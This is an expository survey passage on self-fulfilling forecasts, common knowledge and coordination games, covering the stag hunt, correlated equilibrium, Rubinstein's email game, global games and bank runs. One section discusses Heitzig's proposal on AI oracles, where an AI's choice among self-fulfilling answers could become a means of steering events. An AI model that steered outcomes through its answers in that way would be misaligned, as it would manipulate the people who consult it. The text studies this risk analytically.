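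For yes-or-no events, if the newspaper knows a limit on the slope of f, it can design a scoring rule under which the best report is as close as it likes to the probability that results. But every such rule makes the incentive for accuracy much stronger at some probabilities than at others. For a slope of up to 1 and an error of at most 0.01, the rule used in the proof makes the incentive about 130,000 times as strong near two thirds as near one half. No newspaper could pay a person on that scale, and a machine trained with the rule might learn to forecast badly around one half. With three or more outcomes, some error is unavoidable under any proper rule, and for small slopes it grows at least in proportion to the slope.

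A rule that ensures accuracy also makes the forecaster prefer some accurate forecasts to others. For yes-or-no events, she does best with either the highest fixed point or the lowest. In the bank-run example, the rule from the proof would pay her most for forecasting a 0.9 chance of a run. If the same rule were applied to the event that there is no run, it would pay her most for forecasting a 0.1 chance of a run.

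Oesterheld and colleagues therefore consider other ways to reward forecasters. If a forecaster treats the current probability of the event as given, reports it, and repeats this as the probability changes, she can stop only at a fixed point. Prediction markets behave similarly if each trader has little influence on the price. Neither method rewards anyone for steering towards a particular fixed point, but the starting forecast then determines which one they reach, regardless of whether that fixed point is a good one.

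### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes that a forecaster shouldn't pick a fixed point. He is concerned with AI systems that only answer questions. If several answers would each come true, the system's rule for choosing among them could become a means of steering events. He doesn't object to answers influencing people, since that is why people ask. In his example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, so 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced.

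The system could instead report a set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the answer C. Heitzig requires C to contain exactly the values f(C′) for all sets C′ within C, including the empty set, which stands for giving no answer. He does so because someone who hears C may narrow it down and act on the smaller set. Under his requirement, the resulting probability still lies in C however the answer is narrowed, and every value in C could come about. Requiring only that f(C) lie in C would be too weak, because the set containing only 0.1, the set containing only 0.9, and the whole range from 0 to 1 could all pass.

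Enlarging C can only add to the collection of values f(C′). The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such a map has a smallest fixed point, which the system reports. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, the Knaster–Tarski theorem doesn't require continuity. If the answer has no effect on the event, the smallest fixed point contains only the ordinary forecast.

The result is easy to calculate if the system reports only unbroken ranges, a higher forecast never lowers the probability, and announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing some single number in it. The range then runs from the probability with no announcement to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from there. In the bank-run example, if the chance of a run would be 0.3 without a forecast, publishing 0.3 would lower it to about 0.25, publishing 0.25 would lower it to about 0.2, and so on down to 0.1. The newspaper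 should therefore announce a range of 0.1 to 0.3. If the chance without a forecast were 0.7, it should announce 0.7 to 0.9.

The method leaves out fixed points that correction wouldn't reach. In Heitzig's version of the founder's story, the probability if no answer is given is 0.4, and the smallest set consists of the values from 0.10 to about 0.26 and a few scattered points up to 0.40, so the founder would never hear that 0.9 was possible. Heitzig offers a second rule that includes every accurate single forecast, but it gives her a range from 0.1 to 0.9, which tells her very little. He calls the choice between the rules a real modelling decision. Whoever makes that choice still has some influence over what the founder hears, but they make it once, in advance, rather than for each question.

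A set of self-consistent forecasts also helps an adviser more than an agent. The newspaper can decline to choose between a calm forecast and an alarming one, but Ann has to take one of the boxes. To calculate the set, the system must also know how people would respond to every answer it might give, but it can observe only their response to the answer it does give. Heitzig leaves open how it could learn the other responses. Demski's robot couldn't learn the equivalent facts about its motor.

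## Common knowledge and equilibria that sustain themselves

The predictor had already filled Ann's two boxes when she chose. When Ann and Ben are trying to meet, however, Ben is still deciding, and his choice depends on what he expects her to do. To forecast his choice, Ann has to know something about what he knows, including what he knows about her.

### Knowing that others know

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The difference can matter even when an announcement tells nobody anything new, as in a puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) sets the puzzle at a barbecue.

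Suppose Ann and Ben have sauce on their faces and Cara does not. Each can see the others' faces but not their own. All three know that somebody is messy, since Ann can see Ben and the other two can see Ann. The cook then announces that at least one of them is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped their face.

1. Before the announcement, Ann doesn't know that Ben knows somebody is messy. If her own face is clean, he sees two clean faces.
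2. After it, she knows that if her face were clean, Ben would realise that he was the messy one and wipe his face at the first ring.
3. He does nothing at the first ring, so she concludes that her face is messy. Ben reasons in the same way about her.
4. Both wipe their faces at the second ring.

Without the announcement, Ann would learn nothing from watching Ben, however many times the cook rang, because he would do nothing whether her face was clean or messy.

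The philosopher David Lewis made the endless-series definition familiar in his book *Convention* (1969). In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann found a way to check for common knowledge without going through the series. One starts from the actual situation and moves to any situation that somebody can't rule out, then to any that somebody couldn't rule out there, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation one can reach. At the barbecue, before the announcement, Ann can't rule out that only Ben is messy, and in that situation Ben couldn't rule out that nobody is. Two steps therefore lead to a situation in which every face is clean. After the announcement nobody would consider that situation possible, so no series of steps leads to it.

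A second definition of common knowledge refers to itself. The philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed it in 1977, and Jon Barwise later made it precise. On this definition, E is common knowledge if a proposition C is true, where C holds exactly when everyone knows both E and C. The diners all hear the cook, and each knows that they all hear him. C is a fixed point of a function that takes propositions to propositions, rather than probabilities to probabilities. An impossible proposition is also a fixed point of this function, since nobody can know it, so the definition uses the least demanding fixed point. Under the usual assumptions about knowledge, the two definitions agree about which facts are common knowledge.

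Nobody can think through an endless series. Lewis's answer was that people need only have a reason to believe each step, whether or not they ever consider it. At the barbecue, three conditions are enough:

1. Everyone has reason to believe that the cook made his announcement.
2. The announcement gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe he made it.
3. The announcement gives everyone reason to believe that somebody is messy.

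The higher levels follow if the diners also have reason to think that they all draw the same conclusions from the announcement. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what people share need not be knowledge or even true. For example, a false rumour shouted across the lobby of Merton's bank would meet all three conditions.

### The stag hunt

Suppose two hunters, Ann and Ben, must each decide separately whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone.

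| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Ann has credence q that Ben will hunt stag, then hunting stag is worth 4q to her and hunting hare is worth 3. She should hunt stag only if q is at least three quarters. The same is true of Ben, so to forecast his choice she must estimate how confident he is that she will hunt stag. That depends on how confident he thinks she is about him, and so on. Her forecast of his choice therefore depends on his forecast of the choice she is trying to make.

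The series of forecasts does not determine how likely either hunter is to hunt stag. Every forecast in the series is correct if both are sure that the other will hunt stag, and also if both are sure that the other will hunt hare. If they share a credence p that the other will hunt stag, both hunt hare when p is below three quarters and stag when it is above, so certainty of either outcome is a fixed point. If each hunts stag with probability exactly three quarters, neither can do better by changing, but any drop in their shared credence leads both to hunt hare.

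A rumour can be self-fulfilling here even if nobody believes it. Suppose people say that Ben always hunts hare. Ben knows this is false, and Ann doesn't believe it either. But if Ben thinks Ann believes it, he expects her to hunt hare, so he hunts hare too.

Michael Chwe's model of revolts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, shows why such beliefs about beliefs matter. Suppose four people would each join a revolt if at least three people took part, counting themselves. They sit in a square, and each knows how willing her two neighbours are, so each knows of three willing people, including herself. But Ann, one of the four, doesn't know whether the person opposite her is willing. If that person were unwilling, each of Ann's neighbours would know of only one willing partner, Ann, and would stay at home. Ann can't rule this out, so she stays at home, and so does everyone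 else for the same reason. If three of the four talk to one another, their willingness is common knowledge among them and they can revolt.

Even then, staying at home is an equilibrium, because none of them wants to revolt alone. Chwe assumes the largest possible revolt takes place. In his model, common knowledge makes it safe to revolt if the others do, but it doesn't explain why each person expects the others to.

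### How the loop gets started

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Neither can simply predict where the other will go, because each will go wherever they think the other expects them. Schelling thought each would look for a place so obvious that both would be sure it was obvious to both. Such a place is now called a focal point. If both love cappuccino, and each knows the other does, they will probably meet at the coffee bar.

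The coffee bar only has to stand out for some reason other than the couple's forecasts, which gives those forecasts a starting point. It need not be a better meeting place than the lifts. This explains how people manage to meet, but it does not show that going to the coffee bar is rationally required. A person has reason to go to the place that stands out only if they expect the other person to be guided by its standing out. Schelling's couple base that expectation on their knowledge of how people like themselves think.

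Precedent can do the same work when a situation recurs. If Ann and Ben hunted stag together last week, each can expect the other to do so again, and every successful hunt gives them more evidence. Lewis built his theory of convention on this kind of case. He calls a regularity in behaviour a convention in a group if it is true, and common knowledge in the group, that:

1. everyone conforms to it;
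2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that all but one do;
5. some alternative regularity exists that everyone would likewise prefer everyone to follow, provided that all but one did.

Driving on the right is a convention by this definition, because drivers would want to keep left just as much if everyone else did. The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary in the sense that other fixed points were available, and people keep to this one because they expect one another to.

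Lewis requires common knowledge because people can coordinate on false beliefs about each other. Suppose Ann and Ben both hunt stag, each thinking that the other acts mindlessly, like a machine. They forecast each other's actions correctly and catch the stag, but each is wrong about why the other is there. Lewis would not call this a convention. The same problem appears one level higher if each recognises that the other is choosing sensibly but wrongly thinks that the other takes them for a machine. Requiring common knowledge rules out such mistakes at every level.

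The stag hunt fits his definition badly. The fourth condition would require a hare hunter to prefer that the other hunt hare too, but she gets 3 whatever he does. Peter Vanderschraaf's broader definition covers both ways of hunting. It requires only an equilibrium in which anyone who deviated alone would do worse, and common knowledge that everyone follows it and would have followed another if they had held different beliefs about one another.

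### What common knowledge of rationality settles

Common knowledge of Ann's and Ben's rationality and payoffs sometimes settles what they will do. If a hare were worth 5 to Ben, he would hunt hare whatever he expected of Ann, since a stag is worth only 4. Ann would know this, so she would hunt hare too.

Common knowledge of rationality usually settles much less. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently called the strategies that a player can choose without contradicting it "rationalizable". In the original stag hunt both strategies are rationalizable, and so are all four combinations of them. For example, Ann may hunt stag because she is sure that Ben will hunt stag, and she is sure of this because she thinks he expects her to hunt stag. Ben may hunt hare because he is sure that Ann will hunt hare, and he is sure of this because he thinks she expects him to hunt hare. Each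 believes that the other is choosing sensibly given a sensible belief, and so on at every level, but Ann ends up with nothing.

Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, reports that Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey concluded from such cases that no principle of rationality specifies what probabilities players should give to each other's moves. Whether the other player is rational, and what he believes, are empirical questions. Players can therefore choose the best moves given their beliefs without reaching a Nash equilibrium.

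When people move in turn, knowledge of rationality appears to rule out more outcomes. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Both would gain by helping each other with the harvest, but the farmer who gets help first has no reason to return it. The other foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose part of their crop. This reasoning is less secure in longer games. Suppose it implies that the first player should end the game at once, but he continues. The second player can no longer assume he is rational, so she may have no idea what he will do next. Ken Binmore, Philip Reny and Cristina Bicchieri have argued that, for this reason, too much common knowledge can undermine the prediction it was supposed to support.

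### When beliefs form a Nash equilibrium

A common justification of Nash equilibrium is that Ann plays her part because she expects Ben to play his, and he plays his because he expects her to play hers. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, remarks that many people will find this "a plain old circular argument: consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, shows that the players generally need less than common knowledge of what they will do, although the argument suggests that they need it.

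If each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, even if no player knows anything about what the others know. This follows almost directly from the definition, because each player is choosing a best reply to what the others actually do.

Aumann and Brandenburger's example appears to have the same payoffs as the café and the park. Ann and Ben each know that the other will go to the park, so both are right to go there. But Ann thinks there is an even chance that Ben considers her equally likely to go to either place. In that case the café would be worth 1 to him and the park only ½, so it would be irrational for him to go to the park. The two are in equilibrium at the worse of the two places, even though Ann is seriously unsure what Ben believes and whether he is rational.

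Aumann and Brandenburger treat a mixed strategy as a description of one player's uncertainty about what another will do, which they call a conjecture. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, each other's conjectures, and that both are rational.

The stag hunt shows why. If Ben thinks that Ann might hunt either stag or hare, and he knows that she is rational, then both choices must be best replies to her conjecture about him. This requires her credence that he will hunt stag to be exactly three quarters. She is then unsure what he will do, so by the same reasoning his credence that she will hunt stag must also be three quarters. If he is certain what she will do, the same reasoning leaves only both hunting stag or both hunting hare. These three cases are the equilibria of the game.

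With three or more players, two of them may have different conjectures about a third. The result then requires the stronger assumptions that the conjectures are common knowledge and that the players have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior can't disagree about the probability of an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge, so under these assumptions everyone has the same conjecture about each player.

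One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows that, without a common prior, players' beliefs can be common knowledge and still not form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails, and Ann wins if they match while Ben wins if they don't. Cara can take a sure 2 or a bet that pays 3 if they match and nothing otherwise. Ann and Ben each think the other is equally likely to choose heads or tails. Cara thinks the same about each of them, but she also thinks their choices will match three times in four. The bet is then worth 2.25 to her, so she takes it. All of this can be common knowledge. Yet in a Nash equilibrium the players choose independently, so Ann and Ben would match half the time, the bet would be worth 1.5 and Cara should take the 2.

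These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because people can reach an equilibrium by accident. The conditions are also demanding, since one rarely knows exactly what someone else thinks. As a possible exception, Aumann and Brandenburger suggest a car buyer who has seen the statistics on which a salesman bases his expectations of customers, but they caution against making too much of the example. They call the link between the infinite regress and common knowledge "murky". Their theorems identify beliefs that are consistent with one another but don't explain how people come to hold them.

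### The better of two ways to match

The café and the park form what game theorists call a Hi-Lo game, with one better and one worse way to match and no conflict of interest. It seems obvious that Ann and Ben should go to the café, but the usual reasoning does not get them there:

1. Ann should go to the café if her credence that Ben will go there is above one third.
2. Ben is rational, so he will go there if his credence that she will go there is above one third.
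3. Whether it is depends on what he thinks she expects of him, which depends on what he thinks she thinks he expects of her, and so on.
4. The payoffs and common knowledge of rationality do not determine any of these credences.

The argument therefore doesn't rule out the park. One could add a principle that rational players choose whichever equilibrium is better for everyone, but that assumes what the argument was meant to prove. The café may also be a focal point because it is better. That is surely part of why people would choose it, but a neon sign over the park could make the park a focal point too.

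The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden argued that Ann should ask what she and Ben should do as a team, rather than what she should do given what Ben will probably do. The four combinations of their choices are then options for the pair, worth 2, 0, 0 and 1 to each of them, so the best option is for both to go to the café. Ann does her part by going. She no longer needs a forecast of Ben's choice to rank the options, just as a writer who compares whole posts need not predict her own later decisions.

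But Ann can carry out only her half of the plan. If Ben still reasons as an individual and expects her at the park, she will sit in the café alone. Bacharach allowed for this by supposing that each person reasons as a team member only with some probability w. In the stag hunt, we can assume that anyone who doesn't reason this way hunts hare. If team members hunt stag, the pair's expected total is then 8w² + 2w(1 − w) × 3 + (1 − w)² × 6, or 8w² − 6w + 6. If they hunt hare, it is 6. Hunting stag is therefore better for the team only if w is above three quarters, the same figure as before.

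This is still progress if w describes Ben's habits, because Ann can learn from long acquaintance that he tends to think of the two of them as a team. But if he thinks this way only when he expects her to, the loop returns. It is also unclear why Ann should adopt the team's point of view at all. Bacharach regarded it as a way of seeing the situation that people fall into, especially when their interests coincide. That may well explain psychologically why people go to the café, but the puzzle was to explain why going is the rational choice.

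### Correlated equilibrium

Aumann answers the charge of circularity with a weaker kind of equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Ben are playing Chicken, driving towards each other on a narrow road, with the payoffs Aumann uses for this game.

| | Ben gives way | Ben drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann gives way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ann drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two Nash equilibria, either Ann or Ben gives way and the other drives on. In a third, each gives way with probability two thirds and has an expected payoff of 4⅔. They can do better if a friend hides a pea under one of three shells and uses its location to choose a plan: both give way, only Ann does, or only Ben does. The friend tells each of them only their own part.

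If the friend tells Ann to give way, she thinks Ben is equally likely to give way or drive on. Giving way is then worth 4 to her and driving on 3.5. If the friend tells her to drive on, she knows that Ben will give way, so driving on is worth 7 and giving way 6. She does best to obey in both cases, and so does Ben. They get 5 each on average. A correlated equilibrium is a system of recommendations that nobody gains by disobeying if the others obey.

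Aumann then removes the friend. He considers a set of possible states of the world, each specifying everything any player might be unsure about, including every player's action. The players have a common prior over these states, and each then learns something about the state, including their own action. If every player in every state chooses the best action given what they know, the probability distribution over combinations of actions is a correlated equilibrium. Whatever information leads Ann to give way replaces the friend's recommendation. The result follows because an action that is best for Ann given each piece of information on which she takes it is also best on average over all of them.

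This argument avoids the circularity that Aumann complained of, because it does not assume that the players know or expect any particular equilibrium. But it relies heavily on the common prior, which rules out the mismatched hunters, each of whom was certain of something false. It also leaves many possibilities open. In the stag hunt, the correlated equilibria include both players hunting stag, both players hunting hare, and every lottery between the two.

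Aumann's states include Ann's own action, so her prior gives her a credence of two thirds that she will give way. Levi cannot accept this, because he denies that a deliberating agent can have credences about her own actions. For the same reason, he cannot accept that Ann is certain of her action while she compares it with the alternative. Aumann replies that the model describes the game from the point of view of an outside observer, who doesn't know what the players will choose. Ann also has to consider that point of view, because Ben doesn't know what she has learned. Aumann and Brandenburger add that Ann may do something else if she wants to, but the state of the world is then a different one.

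The reply answers the worry about freedom, but not all of Levi's complaint. Ann can check that giving way is best using only her credences about Ben given that she gives way, so she could leave the figure of two thirds out of her deliberation. But the common prior links her credences about Ben to his about her, and anyone who knows both can calculate the two thirds. Levi would therefore have to reject the common prior, and with it the theorem in this form.

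Aumann's test is also close to Jeffrey's test of ratifiability, because Ann must still prefer her action once she knows she will take it. The forum post *An extension of Aumann's approach for reducing game theory* interprets Aumann's "rationality" as causal decision theory plus knowledge of one's own action, and extends the model to agents who follow evidential decision theory.

### In what sense an equilibrium is a loop

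In the stag hunt, neither Ann's choice nor Ben's causes the other, so it is not obvious what is circular. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise answer. It represents a game as a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the stag hunt, arrows run from each player's choice to both payoffs. No arrow joins the two choices, and no path leads back to where it started.

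A second layer of variables makes the game "mechanised". Every choice gets a variable for the decision rule behind it, such as "hunt stag" or "hunt stag with probability three quarters". Every other event gets a variable for the probabilities that govern it. Arrows run from each of these variables to the event it governs, and also to any decision rule whose best version depends on it. Ann's best rule depends on Ben's and his depends on hers, so arrows run both ways between their rules and form a cycle, even though there is no cycle among the events.

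If both players choose best responses, a solution of the cycle is a pair of rules that are best responses to each other, or a Nash equilibrium. The stag hunt has three solutions. The cycle therefore represents circular reasoning, not a closed causal chain. Its arrows show what each best response depends on, but not how the players find a solution or why they settle on one rather than another.

The two layers can differ even when one choice does cause another. In Hammond and colleagues' main example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm that can see her education but not her temperament decides whether to hire her. A job adds 5 to her payoff. University lowers it by 1 if she is hard-working and by 2 if she is lazy, which are equally likely. Her education influences the hiring decision, which comes later and can't influence her education. But the rules that she and the firm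 use to decide depend on each other. In one equilibrium the firm hires people without degrees, so nobody goes to university and the worker's payoff is 5. In another, the firm rejects people without degrees often enough to make going worthwhile, so everyone goes and her average payoff is 3.5.

The model also distinguishes two ways of interfering with a game. Suppose Ann and Ben are in the equilibrium in which both hunt hare, and somebody forces Ben to hunt stag after both have settled on their rules. This changes an event but not Ann's rule, so she still hunts hare and Ben gets nothing. If she instead learns before choosing that he will have to hunt stag, the interference fixes his rule and removes the arrow from her rule to his. This breaks the cycle and leaves only one solution, in which she hunts stag too.

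Hammond and colleagues assume that either every player knows about an intervention before choosing or none does. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to interventions that only some players can see. Suppose a sponsor guarantees Ben a payoff of 4 whenever he hunts stag, so that stag is better for him whatever Ann does. If only Ben knows of the guarantee, he hunts stag, but Ann still expects him to hunt hare, so she hunts hare. If Ann also knows of the guarantee, and knows that Ben knows, she hunts stag too.

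## Coordination without full common knowledge

Without a sponsor's guarantee, Ann and Ben will each hunt stag only if sufficiently confident that the other will. Common knowledge of the situation makes such confidence possible, but people rarely have full common knowledge. Messages get lost, and two people looking at the same thing see it slightly differently. These gaps often hardly matter, but they sometimes eliminate an equilibrium that both would have liked.

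### Rubinstein's email game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which no number of confirmations helps two people coordinate. Suppose Ann and Ben usually meet at the café, which is open three days in four. When it is closed, they want to meet at the park, which is a long walk away. Meeting in the right place is worth 10 to each of them. Anyone who goes to the park alone loses 15, and every other result is worth 0.

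Only Ann learns whether the café is open. If it is closed, her computer emails Ben's. Each computer automatically confirms every email it receives, including confirmations, and each email has a 10 percent chance of getting lost. Eventually one is lost, and the exchange stops. Ann and Ben each see how many emails have reached them, and then set off.

1. If the café is open, Ann goes there, because the park could never bring her more.
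2. If Ben has received nothing, there is a 97 percent chance that the café is open, so he goes there.
3. Suppose the café is closed and Ann has received no confirmation. Either her email got lost, which has a probability of 0.1, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that it was her email is therefore 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and in that case Ben is at the café. Going to the park is worth at most 0.47 × 10 − 0.53 × 15, or about −3.2, while going to the closed café is worth 0. She goes to the café.
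4. Suppose Ben has received one email and nothing after it. There is again a 0.53 chance that his own last email got lost. Ann would then be in the position described in step 3 and would go to the café, so he goes there too.
5. The same calculation applies to Ann if she has received one confirmation, to Ben if he has received two emails, and so on.

After twenty emails, both know that the café is closed, and each knows that the other knows, through many levels. They still go to the café, because going to the park makes sense only for someone at least 60 percent confident of meeting the other there, and at each step of the argument that confidence is at most 47 percent. A more reliable network would not help. Even if only one email in a thousand got lost, a missing confirmation would still be slightly more likely to mean that one's own email had failed, because the confirmation could be lost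 only if that email had arrived.

The result depends on the payoffs. If a wasted trip to the park meant a loss of only 5, the necessary confidence would be one third. Ann could then go to the park whenever the café was closed, Ben could go whenever he had received an email, and neither would want to change. Lederman's dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* notes that in ordinary life, the gain from coordinating is usually larger than the loss from a failed attempt.

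The automatic confirmations also matter. If the system allowed only Ann's first email and no reply, she could go to the park with an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5, and Ben would know where to find her. Rubinstein showed that limiting the number of emails can make coordination possible. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson later studied a version in which sending messages is voluntary and paying attention to them is costly. Lederman reports that they found equilibria in which the players coordinate after finitely many messages, and showed that these are evolutionarily stable when the costs are small, whereas ignoring all messages is not.

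### Two investors who see slightly different figures

Players can also lack common knowledge when nobody sends any messages. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed this in 1993 with what they called global games, in which each player has a slightly different estimate of the payoffs.

Suppose Ann and Ben each decide whether to invest in a project. Investing pays t if the other invests too and t − 1 if not, and not investing pays 0. If Ann thinks Ben will invest with probability q, her expected payoff from investing is t − (1 − q), so she should invest if q is at least 1 − t. When t is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where both invest and one where neither does.

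Now suppose that t is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range that extends below 0 and above 1. Ann and Ben each see t with a separate error, equally likely to be anything up to 0.05 in either direction. Ann's best estimate of t is then the figure she sees. Ben's figure is within 0.1 of hers and is equally likely to be higher or lower.

1. If Ann sees a figure below 0, she doesn't invest, because she would expect a loss even if Ben were certain to invest.
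2. Ben knows this. If he sees exactly 0, there is an even chance that Ann's figure is below 0, so investing is worth at most 0 − ½ to him. It is still a losing choice at figures slightly above 0, up to about 0.06.
3. Ann knows that Ben won't invest below 0.06, so by the same reasoning she won't invest below about 0.12.
4. In general, if neither invests below some figure k, someone who sees k can expect at most k − ½. This is negative as long as k is below ½, so the limit keeps rising until it reaches ½.
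5. Above 1, investing pays whatever the other does. If both invest above k, someone who sees k can expect at least k − ½, so the upper limit falls until it too reaches ½.

| Rounds of reasoning | Don't invest below | Invest above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Only one equilibrium is left, in which each player invests on seeing a figure above ½ and stays out on seeing one below it. Smaller errors slow the convergence but don't change the ½ threshold. If t is 0.3, both would gain by investing together, and both can see that t is above 0. But someone who sees 0.3 can't rule out that the other sees 0.2, someone who sees 0.2 can't rule out 0.1, and a few more steps lead to figures at which investing loses even if both do it, so by Aumann's test it is not common knowledge that t is above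 0.

The argument requires a lot of reasoning from the players. With these errors, they need eight rounds to rule out investment at 0.3, and each round relies on the other player having completed the previous one.

### Bank runs and currency attacks

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of bank runs in 1983. As an example with simple numbers, suppose 100 people each deposit 100. The bank invests the money, which doubles if left invested but only keeps its value if the bank sells early. Anyone may withdraw 120 early, and 20 people will need to. If nobody else withdraws, the bank pays out 2,400 and the other 7,600 doubles to 15,200, or 190 for each of the 80 who waited. If everyone tries to withdraw, the money runs out after 83 people, and someone who waited would get nothing.

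Waiting is better as long as no more than 66 people withdraw. A calm bank and a run are therefore both equilibria, even though the bank's investments are equally sound in each. A newspaper could accurately forecast either one. Deposit insurance removes the run equilibrium, because an insured depositor no longer needs to forecast what the others will do. Nothing in the model determines when an uninsured bank will suffer a run. Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner addressed this in 2005 by giving the depositors in the model slightly different information about the bank's investments. Only one equilibrium then remains, in which depositors run if the investments look bad enough.

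Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin had already done the same for currencies in 1998. In a simplified version of their model, a government defends a fixed exchange rate unless the share of speculators who attack it exceeds the government's strength s. Attacking costs a speculator 0.4 and pays 1 if the rate collapses. If s is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, everyone attacking is an equilibrium, and so is nobody attacking.

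If each speculator instead sees s with a small private error, there is a single cutoff, and speculators who see a figure below it attack. A speculator whose figure is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent. She has no idea how her figure ranks among the others, so she thinks the share attacking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If s* is the greatest strength at which an attack succeeds, she puts the probability of a collapse at 1 − s*. For her to be indifferent, this must equal the cost of 0.4, so s* is 0.6.

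Governments with a strength below 0.6 fail to maintain their exchange rate, and stronger ones keep it. Raising the cost of attacking to 0.7 would lower the cutoff to 0.3. The version with two equilibria cannot give such a definite prediction. The collapse is still self-fulfilling in the sense that a government with a strength of 0.5 would survive if nobody attacked, but speculators attack because they expect one another to.

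The argument above assumes that information is mostly private. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben, the two investors, both read in a newspaper that t is about 0.5. The errors in the newspaper's figure and in their private figures now follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1, so each investor estimates t by averaging the published figure and the private one. If Ann's average is well above 0.5, she expects Ben's to be closer to the newspaper's figure and therefore lower than hers, and if it is well below 0.5, she expects his to be higher. The argument for ½ relied on Ben's estimate being equally likely to be above or below Ann's, which is no longer true in these cases.

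Three cutoffs are now consistent. Ann and Ben may both invest when their best estimates are above roughly 0, above ½, or above roughly 1. If their private errors shrink to a standard deviation of 0.01, they almost ignore the newspaper, and only the cutoff at ½ remains consistent. A central bank that publishes good statistics may therefore make a speculative attack harder to predict, because everyone knows that everyone else has read them.

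### Common p-belief

In the email game, Ann and Ben can have dozens of levels of knowledge and still lack the confidence to act. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a condition based directly on confidence, called common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone believes it this strongly, and so on without end. If p is 1, this is nearly common knowledge.

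Suppose a notice says there are stags in the forest, and Ann and Ben each have a 95 percent chance of reading any notice. If both have read it, each is 95 percent confident that the other has. The notice is not common knowledge, because neither can be sure the other has read it, but it is common 0.95-belief. Whenever both have read the notice, each gives a probability of 0.95 to both having read it, so each also gives at least 0.95 to the other being that confident. The same event supports every higher level of belief, so the figure doesn't fall from one level to the next.

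This is enough for the stag hunt, in which a hunter needs a credence of three quarters that the other will hunt stag. If both plan to hunt stag after reading a notice, stag is worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 to a hunter who has read it, while hare is worth 3. Both hunting hare regardless of notices is also an equilibrium, so common p-belief makes coordination on stag possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Beyond unison*, an article on making music together, cites the general result that common p-belief with p near 1 allows roughly the same equilibria as common knowledge.

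Common p-belief also explains both failures. In the email game, every level depends on a separate email, and a player whose last email has gone unanswered is at most 47 percent confident that it arrived, short of the 60 percent the players needed. In the investment game, a player who sees exactly k gives the other's figure an even chance of being above k. So it can be common p-belief that both figures are above some level only if p is at most ½. Investing requires a credence of 1 − t, which is below ½ only when t is above ½, and the players switch at t = ½.

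### Does common knowledge explain anything people do?

Lederman argues that common knowledge explains very little. He begins with an older puzzle about two generals who will win if they attack together but lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. According to the usual argument, they never attack, because whoever sent the last message can't be sure it arrived. Lederman imagines the generals exchanging seventeen messages, staying in camp, and having to explain this to their king.

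Attacking together is an equilibrium here, unlike going to the park in Rubinstein's game. Suppose an angel who has foreseen the battle visits each general separately and truthfully says that the other will attack. Each general then has a good reason to attack without being told anything about what the other knows or believes, because a belief about what the other will do is enough.

Lederman thinks people form this belief by estimating how somebody who has received that many messages is likely to behave. Suppose that Ann has received four confirmations in the email game and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Ben will go to the park. She needs only 60 percent, so she should go. More sophisticated players may think about what others think, but only to a depth of two or three. Economists describe this kind of reasoning with level-k models, in which a level-0 player follows a simple habit,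 a level-1 player responds to the habits of level-0 players, and so on.

Lederman considers going to the park rational, even though it is inconsistent with common knowledge of rationality. Other people do stop reasoning after a few levels, and it would be foolish to ignore this when predicting what they will do. His account also explains why people coordinate less often by email than after a public announcement. They have far more experience with announcements, and the email system is strange enough that some compare it to something else and act differently.

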